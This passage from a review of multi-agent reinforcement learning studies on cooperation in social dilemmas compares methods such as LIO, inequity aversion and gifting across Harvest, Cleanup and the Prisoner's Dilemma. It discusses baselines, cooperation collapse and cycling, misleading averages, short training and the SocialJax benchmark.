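| Apple regrowth probability | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Waste probability | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

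When the group grew from three agents to five, the map also became four and a half times as large and apples regrew at a sixth of the rate. The drop in LIO's performance could come from the extra agents, the larger map, or the slower regrowth. The comparison between five and ten agents has fewer confounds, because only the map and the group grew.

Harvest varies just as much between studies. Altmann and colleagues used a version with tagging instead of fines, so envious agents could waste each other's time but couldn't produce the returns far below zero that Mohamed and colleagues saw.

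### Baselines that other researchers set up

The evidence is mixed on whether researchers put less effort into rival methods than into their own. Edward Hughes, the first author of the 2018 study, also co-wrote the LIO study, so its weak result for inequity aversion didn't come from people unfamiliar with the method. Dong and colleagues ran the original authors' code for LIO and inequity aversion, but with settings tuned on other versions of the games.

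Dong and colleagues ran a variant with LIO's code and settings, but raised the cost weight to 0.1, against the 0.0001 that Yang and colleagues used in Cleanup. The variant did poorly with three agents. Dong and colleagues suggest that rewards of any size are harder to learn than a choice between fixed amounts. But ordinary LIO also lets agents give any amount up to a cap, and it learned to cooperate in the same game. The higher cost weight is a more likely cause, given how sensitive LIO is to it.

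Researchers can also change a rival method to compare it with their own. Tang and colleagues gave several methods an extra action for punishing others, including D3C and LOLA, which don't need one. An agent that tries this action at random loses reward and makes others lose it, so the addition may have held some methods back. D3C still learned to leave the other player's coins alone, though more slowly than their new method. This result independently supports the good returns that D3C's inventors reported in the Coin Game in 2020.

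Researchers with rival methods have also got LIO to work. Altmann and colleagues found that it reached high cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs, and it succeeded in Dong and colleagues' three-agent Cleanup. The successes reported in 2020 therefore seem real, but other researchers have had trouble extending them to larger groups, different payoffs or new starting positions.

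### Collapse, cycling and failure to start

A low score at the end of training can mean that agents lost cooperation or that they never had it. Learning curves can tell these apart, and so can a record of the incentives agents gave:

| What happened | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cooperated, then stopped | MATE under oscillating payoffs (2026) | Learning curves fall and don't recover |
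| | Gifting in twelve-agent Harvest (2024) | Returns rise, then decline |
| Cooperation cycled | Peer rewards without homophily in three-agent Cleanup (2021) | Plot of returns and rewards given |
| | LIO in two-agent Cleanup (2021) | Cleaning stops when payments fall, then resumes |
| | D3C in the Coin Game (2020) | Curves for a single run |
| Incentives faded, returns stayed high | Gifts in Stag Hunt (2021) | Proof that no pure equilibrium includes gifts, final outcomes |
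| Agents never cooperated | Inequity aversion in ten-agent Harvest (2021) | Flat learning curves |
| | Inequity aversion in the Prisoner's Dilemma (2026) | Learning curves |
| | Zero-sum gifts in the Prisoner's Dilemma (2024) | Mutual defection |

MATE is the clearest example of cooperation collapsing, because the cause is known. In the experiment by Altmann and colleagues, agents using DRIVE resumed cooperating each time payoffs recovered from almost zero, but agents using MATE did not.

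The best evidence for cycling is a plot by Dong and colleagues of the group's return next to the average reward each cleaner received from other agents. Without homophily, the rewards to cleaners swung widely during training, and the return was closely tied to them. The evidence for cycling under inequity aversion is much weaker. Dong and colleagues write that inequity aversion oscillates in five-agent Cleanup, "which can be proved by its large confidence intervals". But a wide interval shows only that runs differed from each other at the same point in training, which could happen if the five runs cycled out of step or if they settled at different levels.

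Fading peer rewards can be harmless. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues found that peer rewards to the agent that leaves through the door fell to almost nothing, while the agent at the lever still received some. The agents had stopped rewarding behavior that didn't help them. However, Yang and colleagues sorted agents by what they did at the end of training, then averaged the peer rewards each type had received throughout training. If two agents swapped roles halfway, the plot would count the rewards each received in its earlier role under its final role.

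Other results can't settle the question. *MEDIATE* (2024) reports only final scores for gifting, and the average return for inequity aversion in the seven-agent Harvest doesn't show whether the agents ever harvested sustainably.

Sorted this way, the failures of the two families look different. Agents that reward each other have repeatedly reached cooperation and then lost it, or moved in and out of it. Inequity-averse agents have mostly failed to start cooperating, which agrees with the arithmetic for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where guilt gives agents no reason to leave mutual defection. The closest they have come to a collapse is the ambiguous Harvest run from 2022.

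### What averages conceal

The studies also differ in how many times they ran each experiment and for how long:

| Study | Runs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | 20 | 60,000 episodes of 5 steps |
| Yang and colleagues, Cleanup | 5 | More than 40,000 episodes of 50 steps |
| Dong and colleagues | 5 | About 5 million steps |
| Altmann and colleagues | 20 | 40,000 episodes of 150 or 250 steps |

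Kong and colleagues and Tang and colleagues also used five runs, and Mohamed and colleagues used eight. If a scheme fails in one run out of five on average, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time, and twenty runs will all succeed only about 1% of the time. Dong and colleagues plot the median of their five runs, which can look like a success even if two runs failed.

More runs give a better estimate of the average but do not make cycles easier to see. If a pair's total payoff in the running example swings smoothly between 2 and 4, and twenty runs are at random points in the cycle, their average will usually lie between 2.7 and 3.3. A plot of the average would show steady, partial cooperation that no single run had. Plotting runs separately avoids this problem. Kong and colleagues show each agent's reward for only one run, because different agents took on the cleaning in different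 runs and an average would have blurred the roles.

The group's total return doesn't show who does the work, and a measure of equality can be high even when one agent earns nothing. Kong and colleagues use a score of 1 minus the Gini index, where 1 means that all agents earn the same. If three agents earn the same amount and the fourth earns nothing, the score is still 0.75. In four-agent Cleanup, their LASE agents scored 0.802 and agents trained on the group's reward scored 0.496. In the run they describe, the only cleaner earned nothing from the game itself, so the score of 0.802 probably counts the gifts it received. Mohamed and colleagues report the reward of the poorest agent, which would show when one agent earns little or nothing.

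The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Altmann and colleagues judge Harvest by sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect apples. They had good reason not to use returns as their main measure, because they were changing the rewards during training. But a group that eats steadily for all 250 steps scores about 125, while a group that eats a single apple on the last step scores 250. Hughes and colleagues plotted both apples eaten and returns, which let them see the losses to fines.

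Several studies estimate the best possible result by training agents on the group's total reward, but this estimate can be too low. In Kong and colleagues' stag hunt, agents trained this way did worse than LASE agents. Agents in this game leave the map after a successful hunt and get no share of later catches, so those trained on the group's reward tended to wait until the last few steps, when it was often too late to hunt together.

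### Training that stops too early

How long researchers train their agents can determine which result they report. If Lupu and Precup had stopped around episode 2,500, zero-sum gifts would have looked like a clear success in Harvest. Yang and colleagues would not have seen LIO's incentive function start to reward missed shots in Cleanup if they had stopped at episode 35,000.

A collapse in cooperation can take longer to appear than an experiment lasts. Suppose two memoryless agents in the running example have learned to cooperate 99.9% of the time, and all incentives then stop. With a step size of 0.1, they still cooperate about 99.5% of the time after 4,000 updates, the number each agent makes in the experiments of Altmann and colleagues. A learning curve that ended there would look flat, but cooperation falls to 50% after about 5,060 updates. This is close to a worst case, because many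 algorithms reward agents for varying their actions, which keeps them further from certainty and would make the drop come sooner. Still, a flat curve is better evidence of lasting cooperation if the agents were still giving rewards at the end.

The training was short because it was slow. With ten agents, 5 million steps took Dong and colleagues about 115 hours on a graphics card. They say that another method they tested, which rewards agents for influencing each other, typically needs 100 million steps to learn to cooperate. Its poor results after 5 million steps are therefore not evidence that it fails.

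### Replications and a common benchmark

Few studies try to repeat an earlier result exactly. Chelărescu came close for LIO in 2021 by keeping the original settings, and found excessive rewards and cycling in Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues reran inequity aversion in 2026, but with PPO instead of A3C and with new weights. Their result in Harvest differed from the original, and it is hard to tell which change caused the difference.

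Studies would be easier to compare if they used the same games and code. *SocialJax*, a 2025 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, offers nine environments and a separate measure of cooperation for each, such as the number of river cells cleaned. Training runs at least 50 times faster than with existing baselines for Melting Pot, an earlier benchmark, which makes longer experiments with more runs practical. Guo and colleagues note that the original Melting Pot algorithms were never made public, which has made its results hard to reproduce.

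But the algorithms they list do not include inequity aversion, gifting or LIO, though they do include reward sharing and social value orientation (SVO), a relative of inequity aversion. An SVO agent computes an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own, and loses reward in proportion to the gap between this angle and a target. The angle is 45 degrees when rewards are equal, 0 when the agent earns everything, and 90 when it earns nothing while others earn something.

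With a target of 45 degrees, SVO behaves much like inequity aversion with equal weights on envy and guilt. In the running example, mutual cooperation is stable if the penalty is at least 1.27 per radian, and mutual defection is always stable because it gives equal rewards. With a target of 90 degrees, any penalty above 1.27 makes cooperating better whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is no longer stable. Good results for SVO at high target angles would therefore be weak evidence about inequity aversion. SVO is also sensitive to the size of the payoffs. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the angles unchanged but makes the gain from defecting ten times larger, so the penalty must be ten times larger too.

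The benchmark's main PPO curves come from agents that share one neural network, which speeds up training but means that each agent's experience changes the behaviour of all of them. Guo and colleagues say that separate networks keep agents from converging on uniform conventions. Separate networks are therefore a more relevant test of schemes that rely on one agent cleaning while others reward it, or on a few agents exploiting the rest.
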